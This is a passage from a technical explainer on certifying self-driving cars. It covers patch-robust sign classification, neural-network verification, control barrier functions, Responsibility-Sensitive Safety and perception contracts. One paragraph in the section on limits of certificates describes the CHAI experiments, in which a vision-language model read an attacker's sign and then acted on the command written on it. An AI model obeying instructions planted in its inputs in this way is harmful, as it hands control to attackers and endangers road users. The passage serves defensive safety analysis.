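*R* = (*σ*/2) ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B) ).

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and *σ* = 0.25, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −2.33, which gives a radius *R* of about 0.58.

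A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a change of size 0.58, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.01, or 2.7 brightness levels out of 255. A sticker that turns a tenth of the image from black to white changes 307 values by 1. The size of that change is √307, or about 17.5, which is 30 times the 0.58 radius. Turning even a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.7, which also exceeds the radius.

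Adding enough noise to reach 17.5 would make every sign unrecognisable, because with the same probabilities *σ* would have to be about 7.5, several times the whole range from black to white. Randomised smoothing therefore certifies a sign against faint changes across the image, but not against stickers. The certificate is also statistical, because the software has to estimate *p*A and *p*B from random samples.

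### Masking the sticker

A sticker can change pixels by any amount, but only in one place. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this to build a certificate for any image classifier. It covers part of the image with a blank square, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The squares are large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole sticker, wherever it is.

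The software does not know which square that is, so it works in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask in turn. If all the results agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it takes each result that differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask to that image. If the result never changes, it returns that class. If no minority result passes this test, it returns the majority class.

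The proof assumes that the classifier gives the correct class for the clean image under every pair of masks. Suppose somebody then adds a sticker, and one of the masks, *M*, covers it. With *M* in place, the sticker has no effect, so the result is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If all the first-round results agree, they must therefore agree on the correct class. If they disagree, any wrong minority result fails the second round, because one of the second masks is *M*, which restores the correct class. If the correct class is in the minority, it passes the second round and the software returns it. If it is in the majority, no minority result passes, so the software returns the correct majority result.

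Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. It can be very low on traffic signs, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They applied PatchCleanser to signs from the German GTSRB collection and assumed a square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. This required 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, which gave 666 single masks and pairs of masks to check.

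A mask of that size often hides the only part of a sign that distinguishes it from others, such as the digits on a 30 or 80 sign. With the smaller of the two networks, masks near the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The method certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with two masks already applied, favouring masks near the centre. The defence and its proof stayed the same. All figures are percentages of the same 2,000 test signs:

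| Network and training | Ordinary signs, no defence | Ordinary signs, defended | Certified | Attacked signs, no defence | Attacked signs, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, with masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

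With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack because the networks misread so many masked signs. The new training greatly raised certified accuracy. The full system misread an additional 5.5% of ordinary signs compared with an undefended ResNet-50.

No single patch of the assumed size can push accuracy on these test signs below 60.0%. The 85.7% was measured under one attack, which Saxena's group designed against the undefended network. An attacker who planned for the masks could reduce accuracy to anywhere between the two figures. The researchers did not report how many speed-limit signs the improved version certifies, and they tested only digital patches.

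The assumed patch is also small. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the image, the largest permitted patch is a square about nine centimetres wide. McAfee's piece of tape might fit, but a poster or several separate stickers would not. Designers can assume a larger patch or several patches, but they then need larger or more masks, which hide more of the sign.

### Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

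PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on a labelled set of clean test images. A car on the road has no label for the image it sees, and that image may already contain a sticker. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not guarantee the result for individual images in the wild.

The usual test can never certify an image whose patch has fooled the network, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original class and the masked and unmasked results then disagree. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying up to four masks and using separate checks for clean and patched images.

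The evaluation applied patch attacks to 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Among the images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned and certified the correct class for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert's proof assumes that the original image carried at most one patch of the stated size.

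On clean ImageNet photographs, the methods differ mainly in how much accuracy they lose. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of each image.

| Method, patch of about 2% | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, tested in 2026 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| VOT, a smoothing method, tested in 2026 | 71.4% | 41.2% |

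The underlying networks differ, so small differences in accuracy mean little. These figures show no clear rise in certified accuracy since 2021, but researchers have made the methods faster or extended what they guarantee.

Another option is to guarantee a warning instead of the correct class. HiCert (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) warns if any masked copy of the image produces a different class or low confidence. For a patch covering 2% of the image, it reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet from 9.1 percentage points with an earlier method to 0.1. But a warning does not tell a car what the sign means. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can trigger warnings constantly, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

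Slow computation limits the use of all these methods. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs of the network if the predictions from the first round of masks agree, and up to 666 if they do not. At 20 frames per second, that is 720 to 13,320 runs per second for each sign. MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics processor. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres.

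### Masking for detectors

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certificate for detectors against hiding attacks. The software draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides. Some of these masks cover the whole patch, whatever its shape, and may still leave enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. The software adds any new objects to those found in the unmasked image and merges duplicates.

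The defence needs no assumption about the patch's size, but the certificate does. For a square patch covering 1% of the image, the results depended strongly on its position. On VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the better of two detectors had these certified rates when tuned to find 80% of objects in clean images:

| Position of the patch | Objects certified |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% |
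| Close to the object | 55.2% |
| On the object | 22.5% |

Ordinary performance fell slightly, from 93.9% to 92.6% on a standard measure that combines missed and false detections. The guarantee is weak in one respect, because a detected box with the correct class counts even if it barely overlaps the object.

The lowest figure matters most for traffic signs, since attackers usually put stickers on the sign itself. Distant signs are harder to certify. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the image is 144 pixels wide. With a typical field of view of 60 degrees, a sign 60 centimetres wide appears that large only within about seven metres. Beyond that distance, the patch could cover the whole sign, so certification is impossible without assuming a much smaller patch.

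ObjectSeeker also doesn't defend against appearing attacks. It may even help them, because it keeps objects that the detector finds only in a masked image, and these could include false signs.

### Computing the limits of a network

Masking treats the network as a closed box. Bound propagation instead follows a whole set of inputs through the network's calculations. Suppose an attacker can change the brightness of a sign by an amount *x* between −1 and 1, and the network has two neurons:

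*a* = max(0, *x* + 2) and *b* = max(0, *x*).

The network classifies the image as a stop sign if the margin *m* = *a* − 2*b* − 0.5 is positive.

The simplest method computes limits for each neuron separately. Here *a* lies between 1 and 3, and *b* between 0 and 1. These limits allow a margin as low as 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the method proves nothing. This bound is too low because *a* is lowest at *x* = −1 and *b* is highest at *x* = 1, and *x* cannot have both values at once.

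A method called CROWN avoids this by expressing the limits in terms of *x*. Since *x* + 2 never falls below zero, *a* equals *x* + 2. The graph of *b* bends at zero, but between −1 and 1 it never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Substituting these into the margin gives

*m* ≥ (*x* + 2) − (*x* + 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

The *x* cancels out, so the margin is at least 0.5 for every permitted change, and the stop sign is certified.

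In a real network, thousands of neurons may bend within the permitted range. Approximating each bend with straight lines leaves a gap, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, adjusts the lines to tighten the limits. If that is not enough, it splits the problem at a neuron's bend, which removes that neuron's gap because the neuron is exactly straight on either side. But every split can double the number of cases, and 30 splits can produce more than a billion.

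### Sign networks in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives competing tools a network, a set of inputs and a time limit. Each tool must prove that the network behaves correctly on the whole set or find an input for which it fails. One group of problems used three sign classifiers trained on GTSRB. For three images per classifier, the tools had up to eight minutes to decide whether changing each pixel value by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 (presumably on the usual 0–255 scale) could alter the class.

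No tool proved robustness in any of these 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the class in 36 of them, the second-best tool did so in 22, and the third in one. The networks are fragile in those 36 cases, so better proof methods would not help. Two of the three classifiers correctly read more than 95% of ordinary German test signs, so high accuracy on ordinary signs is little evidence of robustness.

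These classifiers are unusual because their designers restricted many of the values inside them to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. A tiny change in the image can flip such a value, which probably makes the networks more fragile and harder to analyse.

The results for detectors were better. In a group of 39 problems named after CCTSDB, a Chinese collection of traffic-sign images, four tools each proved 11 cases and found failures in the other 28. The organisers had not yet published a description of the network or the permitted changes, so the practical value of the 11 proofs is hard to judge. In another group, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases for a small version of the YOLO detector. That network takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers used adversarial training. The proofs show only that the detector's raw output includes at least one box that identifies the object with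 enough confidence.

Training greatly affects what the tools can prove. The photograph classifier trained for changes of 2 brightness levels had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the one trained for 8 levels had 35.5%. Both are far higher than the sign classifiers' zero, although the 45 sign problems are too few for a close comparison.

The proofs also depend on the tools being free of bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN in the main part of the competition and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth.

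### Outside every certificate

All these certificates apply only to attacked images that differ from a clean one by a limited amount. If someone replaces a 30 sign with a convincing 80 sign, the new image is clean, and even a perfect classifier would read 80. The projected speed limit that fooled the Mobileye device worked in much the same way. Only a map, the car's memory or the driver's judgement could have exposed it.

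Light can change a large part of a real sign at once. Suppose a shadow lowers half of the 3,072 values in a small image by 0.3. This change has size 11.8, 20 times the smoothing radius of 0.58, and covers far more than the 2.4% allowed for a patch. Bound propagation could in principle handle shadows given a precise enough description of them, but the sign problems in VNN-COMP covered only small independent changes to pixel values.

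Written commands cause a different kind of failure. In the *CHAI* experiments, the vision-language model read the attacker's sign correctly and then acted on its command. A certificate for the sign's class would not prevent this, because the model did not misclassify the sign. Preventing it would require a guarantee about which text may influence the car's decisions.

The certificates also apply to one image at a time. An attacker with access to the connection between the camera and the computer could record an empty road and play the recording back as the car approaches a stop sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* includes such replays among the attacks on links between a car's components. Each replayed frame is an unaltered photograph, so it satisfies any limit on altered pixels, and it agrees with the frames before it. To detect the replay, the car would have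 to check that each frame came from the camera at that moment, for example through a cryptographic signature that includes the time.

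## What can be proved about steering and braking if the measurements are right?

If a car measures its position, its speed and the gap ahead without error, engineers can use mechanics to prove that it will stay in its lane or stop in time under certain conditions. A proof for a real car must also allow for the errors that a camera adds to both steering and braking. Such a proof is possible only if engineers can also prove the car safe without those errors.

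### Safe states, not just safe positions

A car in the middle of its lane may be about to leave it if it is moving sideways too fast. A proof therefore has to cover the car's whole state, which includes its speed and direction as well as its position. Engineers look for a forward-invariant set of states, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

A function *h* of the state *x* describes the set. It is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. Under some technical conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when *h* is not falling at any point on the boundary.

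A car can choose its commands, so the question becomes whether it always has a command that keeps *h* from turning negative. One could demand that *h* never fall at all, but then a car could never move closer to the lane's edge than it already was. A control barrier function allows *h* to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*).

Here *u* is the command, *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *γ* is a positive constant. The function *h* qualifies if at least one available command satisfies this condition in every relevant state. If *h* starts at 1 and *γ* is 2 per second, *h* is at least about 0.14 after one second and about 0.02 after two, and it never reaches zero. If a gust of wind pushes the car out of the set, *h* becomes negative and the right-hand side positive, so *h* has to rise and the car moves back towards the set.

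### Staying in the lane

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies this to lane keeping. A typical American lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car 6 feet, so the car can move about 0.9 metres to either side of the centre. Let *e* be the cross-track error, *ė* the sideways speed, and *a* the greatest sideways acceleration that the car may use. A car drifting to the right needs a width of *ė*²/2*a* to stop drifting. With distances to the right counted as positive, the safe set is where

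*h* = (0.9 − *e*) − *ė*²/2*a* ≥ 0.

The bracketed expression is the remaining room, and the last term is the room needed. For a drift to the left, the sign of *e* changes.

A car that is 0.5 metres right of centre has 0.4 metres left before it crosses the line. If *a* is 2 m/s² and the car is drifting right at 1 m/s, it needs 0.25 metres to stop drifting, so *h* is 0.15 metres. At 1.5 m/s it needs 0.56 metres, so it will cross the line whatever the controller does, even though it is still in its lane.

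As the car moves, *h* changes at the rate

*ḣ* = −*ė*(1 + *ë*/*a*),

where *ë* is the sideways acceleration. Steering back as hard as permitted makes *ë* equal to −*a*, and *h* then stops falling. A suitable command therefore exists in every state in the set, which is what the proof requires.

Putting this rate into the barrier condition gives a limit on steering:

*ë* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*ė* − 1).

With *γ* at 2 per second, the car drifting at 1 m/s must accelerate back towards the centre at 1.4 m/s² or more. If it had the same drift only 0.15 metres from the centre, *h* would be 0.5 and the limit on its outward acceleration would be zero, so it could keep drifting but not drift faster.

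The limit on *a* also restricts the angle of the front wheels, which can differ by at most *Ma*/*C* from the angle that keeps the sideways speed constant. Here *M* is the car's mass and *C* is the sideways force that the front tyres produce per radian. For a 1,650-kilogram saloon with *C* at 133,000 newtons per radian, the limit is about 1.4 degrees each way. The model assumes a constant forward speed and a tyre force proportional to the tyre's slip angle. Real tyres lose this proportionality when they begin to slide.

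### Correcting only unsafe commands

The barrier condition can act as a filter on another controller. If that controller asks for a command *k*, the filter finds the command *u* that

minimises (*u* − *k*)² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*).

In the example, the filter leaves a request for −1.8 m/s² unchanged because it already satisfies the limit of −1.4 m/s². It replaces a request for 0.5 m/s² to the right with −1.4 m/s². The proof depends only on the filter, so the controller can be a carmaker's existing software or a neural network that nobody can analyse.

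Finding *h* is the difficult part. An *h* based on the lane's width alone would not work, because steering changes the car's sideways acceleration first and its position only later. Ames and colleagues describe a general method in which the designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and sets *h* to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the car began the manoeuvre now. Wherever *h* is not negative, the backup manoeuvre is a permitted command. The lane-keeping function is built this way, and its backup manoeuvre is to steer back as hard as permitted.

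The recipe requires heavy computation for more complicated vehicles, so researchers are still looking for easier constructions. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes one and demonstrates it on collision-free vehicle control.

### Lane keeping and cruise control together

Many cars can keep their lane and their distance at the same time, and each function affects the other. The faster the car is travelling, the faster a given heading error carries it sideways. Turning in its turn slightly changes the car's forward speed. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved both functions safe together by means of a contract:

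- Lane keeping assumes a speed between 15 and 30 m/s (54 to 108 km/h). It guarantees that the car stays within 0.9 metres of the centre, moves sideways at no more than 1 m/s and rotates at no more than 0.3 radians per second.
- Cruise control assumes that the sideways speed multiplied by the rotation rate is at most 0.3 m/s², which follows from the lane-keeping guarantee. It guarantees a speed between 15 and 30 m/s.

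The reasoning holds if both functions start in their safe sets, even though it looks circular. For the contract to fail, there would have to be a first moment when at least one function leaves its safe set. Until then every assumption is true, so the barrier conditions apply and neither function can leave.

Xu and colleagues required cruise control to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead but, for comfort, limited braking to a quarter of gravity, about 2.45 m/s². Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is exactly 1.8 seconds behind one travelling at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 15 metres per second, while full permitted braking reduces the required gap by only 4.4 metres per second, so the car immediately breaks the rule. The safe set therefore has to include an extra distance that depends on both cars' speeds.

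To find the lane-keeping function, the group used a computer to search for polynomials whose required properties it could write as sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so writing a property this way proves it. The program alternated between improving a steering rule and enlarging the safe set. For cruise control, the same method produced a gap so long that other drivers would have cut in, so the researchers instead used formulas derived from the physics of braking.

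The proof's conditions exclude much of ordinary driving. The proof assumes that the road turns at no more than 0.1 radians per second, which at 30 m/s means a bend with a radius of at least 300 metres. It also assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than a quarter of gravity, so it does not cover an emergency stop or a traffic jam. Xu's group tested the controllers on a curved road in CarSim, an industry simulator with a more detailed vehicle model than the one in the proof, and every safety limit held. They had also begun tests on small wheeled robots but had not yet tested the controllers on a full-sized car.

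### The distance needed to stop

Emergency braking must deal with the hard stops that comfortable cruise control leaves out. A car travelling at speed *v* covers *vt* metres during a delay *t*. It then brakes with deceleration *a* for *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The total is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car travels 12.5 metres before braking and 39.1 metres while braking, so it stops in 51.6 metres. With a deceleration of 5 m/s², perhaps on a wet road, it needs 75 metres.

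The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given detection distance. If the car can be sure of detecting a stationary obstacle only within 60 metres and can brake at 5 m/s², it must stay below about 80 km/h. A car that stays below its limit will provably stop in time, as long as the obstacle does not move towards it and the delay, grip and detection distance are no worse than assumed.

### A safe distance to a moving car

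Keeping a full stopping distance behind every moving car would be wasteful, because the car ahead also needs room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, allow for this in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye. Their safe distance is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v*₁ + *αρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

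or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂. The rear car may accelerate by up to *α* during its delay *ρ*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the delay is 0.5 seconds, *α* is 2 m/s², *b* is 6 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres during the delay, by which time it may have reached 26 m/s, and another 56.3 metres while braking. The front car covers 39.1 metres while braking. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's, which is about 30 metres, or 1.2 seconds of driving at 25 m/s.

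The proof has two parts. The formula assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, and checking those two moments is enough. The second part covers the rest of the journey. Before any collision, the gap must first fall below the safe distance. The rear car then has *ρ* seconds to react, after which it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The formula guarantees that this is soon enough, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

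RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the rules require each to correct whichever distance became unsafe last. RSS also has rules for junctions, where right of way is "given, not taken". A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room.

The rules guarantee that a car following them will not cause a collision, and that no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. A car that follows the rules can still be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic can do nothing if another car swerves into it. The guarantee also assumes that the brakes, computers and software work as designed.

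*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS was written as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody could derive the rules' logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since filled part of this gap. It formalised the rules for driving in line and proved that no collisions occur under them, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining decisions with continuous motion. The proof carries over to code generated from the model. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, values RSS more for breaking safety down into concrete conditions that people can check than as a method of driving.

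### Objections to the assumptions

The safe distance is only as good as the numbers in it. The table changes one or two of them at a time, with both cars still travelling at 25 m/s:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The example above | 30 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 38 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 5 m/s² | 41 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 69 m |
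| Snow: rear car brakes at 2 m/s², front car at up to 2.5 | 57 m |
| Snow: rear car brakes at 2 m/s², front car at up to 4 | 104 m |

A driver cannot know how hard the car ahead is able to brake. If the rear car keeps 30 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may hit it at about 35 km/h. This case is plausible, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also use 10 m/s² for a car braking on a motorway. They argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because these define what road users may reasonably expect of each other. Setting them would settle who is to blame, but would not determine how often real cars brake harder than the regulation assumes.

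They give a similar answer on friction, that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. But a car can at best measure its own grip, and the required gap also depends on the grip of the car ahead. In the rows for snow, the gap nearly doubles if the car ahead has better tyres or has reached a gritted stretch.

Caution also reduces traffic flow. With cars five metres long and gaps of 30 metres, a lane at 25 m/s carries about 2,570 cars an hour. If every driver assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the lane would carry about 1,210. A car that never affected anyone else could hardly change lanes in dense traffic. RSS avoids these problems by ruling out some dangers as unreasonable, so any gain in traffic flow comes from accepting a risk.

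Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, which can suddenly make a safe gap unsafe. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible. The car behind must still avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, but RSS guarantees only that it won't be to blame, not that it can avoid the crash.

Hidden road users are the hardest case, because a car that had to expect a vehicle at any speed behind every building could never pull out of a side road. RSS lets the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed and that a child behind a parked car will not run out. Without the second assumption, a car that might first see a child ten metres ahead could drive no faster than about 33 km/h, given a half-second delay before braking at 8 m/s², though many people would want that caution on a residential street.

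A hidden obstacle can cause a crash for which neither vehicle involved is responsible. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, a car needs 45 metres to stop, even braking at 10 m/s², and drivers on busy motorways often keep less distance than that. Under RSS, the following car may assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is false, the following car may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule, while the driver who failed to keep a safe distance avoids the collision.

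### Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre ready

RSS uses fixed formulas for pairs of road users. Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed a different approach, in which the car checks each plan against the surrounding traffic while driving. *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 survey, points out that older methods verify a system before it goes on the road and so cover only the kinds of situation that engineers thought of.

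The check uses reachable sets. Software computes everywhere another car could be at each future moment, given its measured position and speed and limits on how it can accelerate, brake and steer. If the other car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it could be 16 to 21 metres further on after one second and 24 to 44 metres after two. The planned path is safe if it never overlaps these regions.

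Because the regions grow so quickly, a car that had to verify a long journey in advance would find no safe path. It therefore verifies only a short step and a way out. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the cycle:

1. The planner proposes a path made up of the next short stretch of normal driving, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still.
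2. The software checks the whole path against the reachable sets.
3. If the path passes, the car drives the short stretch and the cycle starts again.
4. If it fails, the planner changes the proposal. If no proposal passes in time, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which the software has already verified.

A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one. The survey criticised an earlier version of online verification for offering no alternative when it classified a path as unsafe, and step 4 provides that alternative.

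The 2018 study extended the method to areas that the sensors cannot see. It used a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it needs more free road, so the car has to switch to the fail-safe manoeuvre more often. Stopping from 25 m/s takes 78 metres at 4 m/s², twice the distance needed at 8 m/s².

Because stopping on a motorway is not safe, *SanDRA* (2025) requires a manoeuvre to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as driving under an adaptive cruise controller that has its own proof. A large language model suggests driving decisions, and the software tests them in turn until one passes the reachability check. The software computes the fail-safe manoeuvre in parallel, so the proof does not depend on the quality of the model's suggestions. The check assumes that other road users stay within what traffic law allows, so someone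 driving the wrong way could be outside every region the software has computed.

Online verification is fast enough for a real vehicle in at least some situations. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) reports that researchers demonstrated it for automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX.

### When the brakes differ from the model

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested a controller based on a control barrier function on a full-sized heavy truck without a trailer, which received data by radio from a vehicle ahead. They call it the first experimental test of such a controller on an automotive system. The controller had kept the truck safe in simulation with a simplified model. On the real truck, it failed to keep the safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard,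 and the researchers depict the outcome as a collision. The failure came from responses of the truck's braking system that the model left out, not from the measurements.

The group then measured the difference between commanded and actual braking and added a margin for it. In its basic form, the stricter condition is

*ḣ* ≥ −*γh* + *g*²/*ε*,

where *ḣ* is the rate that the model predicts, *g* is how strongly the command affects *h*, and *ε* is a constant that the designer chooses. If the actual command differs from the intended one by up to *δ*, the true rate can be lower by |*g*|*δ*. The added term makes up for most of that, and the remaining shortfall is never more than *εδ*²/4. A truck that starts in the safe set may therefore leave it slightly, but *h* cannot fall below −*εδ*²/4*γ*. A smaller *ε* tightens this bound at the price of earlier and harder braking. With a robust controller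 of this kind, the real truck braked early enough and kept its distance.

Leaving the safe set does not always mean a crash, because the set usually includes a buffer. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a simulated truck left its safe set but did not hit the vehicle ahead. Its controller ignored air drag, rolling resistance and delays. A version of the controller that applied a larger margin near danger and a smaller one elsewhere kept the truck inside the set.

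Another option is to estimate the disturbance while driving and correct for it, which avoids braking for a worst case that rarely occurs. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this on simulated cruise control. A filter that relied on the estimate alone could not guarantee safety, because it had no bound on the estimate's error.

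## What can be proved when a neural network steers from camera images?

The lane-keeping proofs described so far treat the car's distance from the lane centre as known. In a real car, a neural network estimates that distance from a camera image or turns the image directly into a steering angle. A proof then has to cover every image the camera could deliver, but nobody can specify that set. Researchers therefore replace it with something they can describe, and the guarantee depends on how well the replacement represents the real images.

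### Which images can a road produce?

A camera half a metre right of the lane centre takes different pictures depending on the sun, the wetness of the asphalt, the age of the lane paint and the dirt on the lens. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) treat the camera as a function of the car's state and its environment. They conclude that trying to prove anything mathematically about this function makes no sense, because nobody knows all the environmental factors or exactly how they affect the image.

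*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of meaningful specifications for neural networks as a second barrier. An engineer can easily say that the car must stay in its lane, but not which patterns of pixels count as a lane.

The certificates for traffic signs avoided this problem by starting from one photograph and allowing a small change to each pixel, but that works badly for steering. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. If a white line shifts by its own width, some pixels go from white to dark grey, which is most of the brightness range. A per-pixel limit loose enough to allow that would also allow images with no line at all, and no network could steer correctly on all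 of them.

### Models that stand in for the camera

In some settings, geometry determines most of the image. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) used the geometry of a landing approach to calculate what an aircraft's camera would see from each position. They combined this calculation with the network that flies the aircraft. The resulting formula maps position to control command, and existing tools could check it. The images were black and white and only 16 by 16 pixels.

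Estornell and colleagues let several objects move separately and compute limits for each pixel of the combined image. These limits provably contain every image the model can produce, but they tested the method only on simple benchmarks such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) comes closer to the look of a real street. It computes limits on everything a moving camera could see in a scene made of up to 750,000 small coloured blobs, which software can build from photographs. Such a scene still has the light and weather of the day it was photographed.

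A neural network can also learn to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained one to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, with two extra inputs to vary the image, and used it to verify a controller that steers the aircraft along the runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they had to shrink the colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale, which cut the number of values from 216,000 to 128, and replace the generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

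A learned generator may never produce some images that a real camera would record, so a proof based on it can miss them. Its extra inputs also usually have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions the proof covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) addressed the second problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* by training a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. On taxiing and braking tasks, it reproduced unseen images more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The first problem remains, and they accept that a guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generator is faithful.

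### Bounding the error instead of the image

For lane keeping, it may be enough to know how wrong the network's estimates can be. A perception contract gives, for each true state *x* of the car, a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
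- Correctness: whichever estimate in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, the car stays in its safe set.

Suppose a car is parallel to its lane and 0.5 metres right of the centre. An estimate of 0.3 metres right of the centre still makes it steer left, so the contract can include that estimate. The contract should exclude an estimate of 0.1 metres left of the centre, because it makes the car steer right, towards the line.

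If both conditions hold, the safe set is forward invariant, so the car never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness by the methods used for perfect measurements, but they can only test conformance. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) state in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that conformance "cannot be formally proven", because no specification defines which images belong to which true state.

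Hsieh and colleagues built an early version of such a contract for LaneNet, a public lane-detection network. They simulated a small electric vehicle that used LaneNet and the Stanley controller at 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, on straight roads with lanes four metres wide. They divided the car's offsets and headings into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a formula for the network's typical estimate, searched for the closest estimate to it that would make the car's error grow, and drew a circle around the typical estimate just small enough to exclude that one. A program checker confirmed that the controller's code meets the safety requirement whenever the network's estimates stay inside these circles.

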